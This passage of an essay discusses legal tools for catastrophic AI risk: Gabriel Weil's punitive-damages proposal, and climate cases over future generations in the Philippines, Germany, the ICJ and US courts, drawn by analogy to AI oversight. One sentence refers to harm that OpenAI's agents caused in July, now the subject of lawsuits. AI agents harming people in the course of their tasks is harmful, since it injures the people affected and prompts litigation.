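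The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims, when a smaller incident could have been a catastrophe. If an AI attack cost its victims $10 million but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion disaster, the expected cost of that disaster was $10 billion, so a court would add $10 billion to the award. The company would then have a reason to prevent disasters it could never pay for.

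This would work only if smaller accidents happened first and someone could estimate how close they came to disaster. American courts would also have to change their approach, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, that would limit them to less than $100 million. Liability can still deter the kind of harm that OpenAI's agents caused in July. A court order or law that applies beforehand is a better remedy for irreversible harm, even if the nonprofits have not proved that they should get the order they want.

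### Courts and people not yet born

Future generations cannot ask for an injunction, but courts have found ways to consider their interests. In 1993, the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of unborn generations.

Germany's Constitutional Court took a different approach in 2021, when it held that a climate law already violated the constitutional freedoms of the young people who had complained. The law shifted an unfair share of the burden of cutting emissions onto their later lives, because it set yearly limits up to 2030 but no adequate ones afterwards. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the law would have allowed it to emit nearly all of that by 2030. Emissions would then have had to fall so abruptly that governments might restrict almost any activity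 that still produced them. Soon after the ruling, legislators moved the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

The court said that the unborn do not yet have individual constitutional rights. It relied instead on the rights of living people who would still be alive after 2030, which avoids the non-identity problem. It also relied on an article of the German constitution that requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations.

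The argument about delay also applies well to AI. Today a government could limit frontier training mainly by monitoring large data centres. As training gets cheaper, enforcing the same limit would require monitoring much smaller clusters of chips. A government that does nothing now may therefore leave people later to choose between intrusive surveillance and no control. Young people today could complain about that without claiming to represent anyone unborn.

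However, the German judges could use scientific estimates of how much carbon dioxide is compatible with a given temperature, and nobody can estimate how much AI development is safe. Delaying emission cuts also leaves more work for later generations, whereas delaying AI could either deprive them of useful technology or give them a safer version of it. Courts therefore can't assume that restraint always benefits the young.

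In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what countries owe one another over climate change. The court said countries must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A country can be responsible for such harm even if many others contribute to it, the court said. It also said the interests of future generations should guide how courts interpret the law.

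By analogy, the United States could not point to China as an excuse for failing to supervise its own AI companies. But the opinion is not binding, and it rests on climate treaties and established duties to protect the environment. No comparable treaty covers superintelligence. The judges could also draw on decades of measurements when they discussed each country's contribution to climate change, and no such record exists for AI.

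American courts offer even less help. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case brought by 21 young people, partly because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan. Young people in Montana had more success in 2024, but they relied on a state constitution that promises a healthy environment to present and future generations. Montana is now one of the eight states suing OpenAI, but it is suing mainly under consumer protection law.
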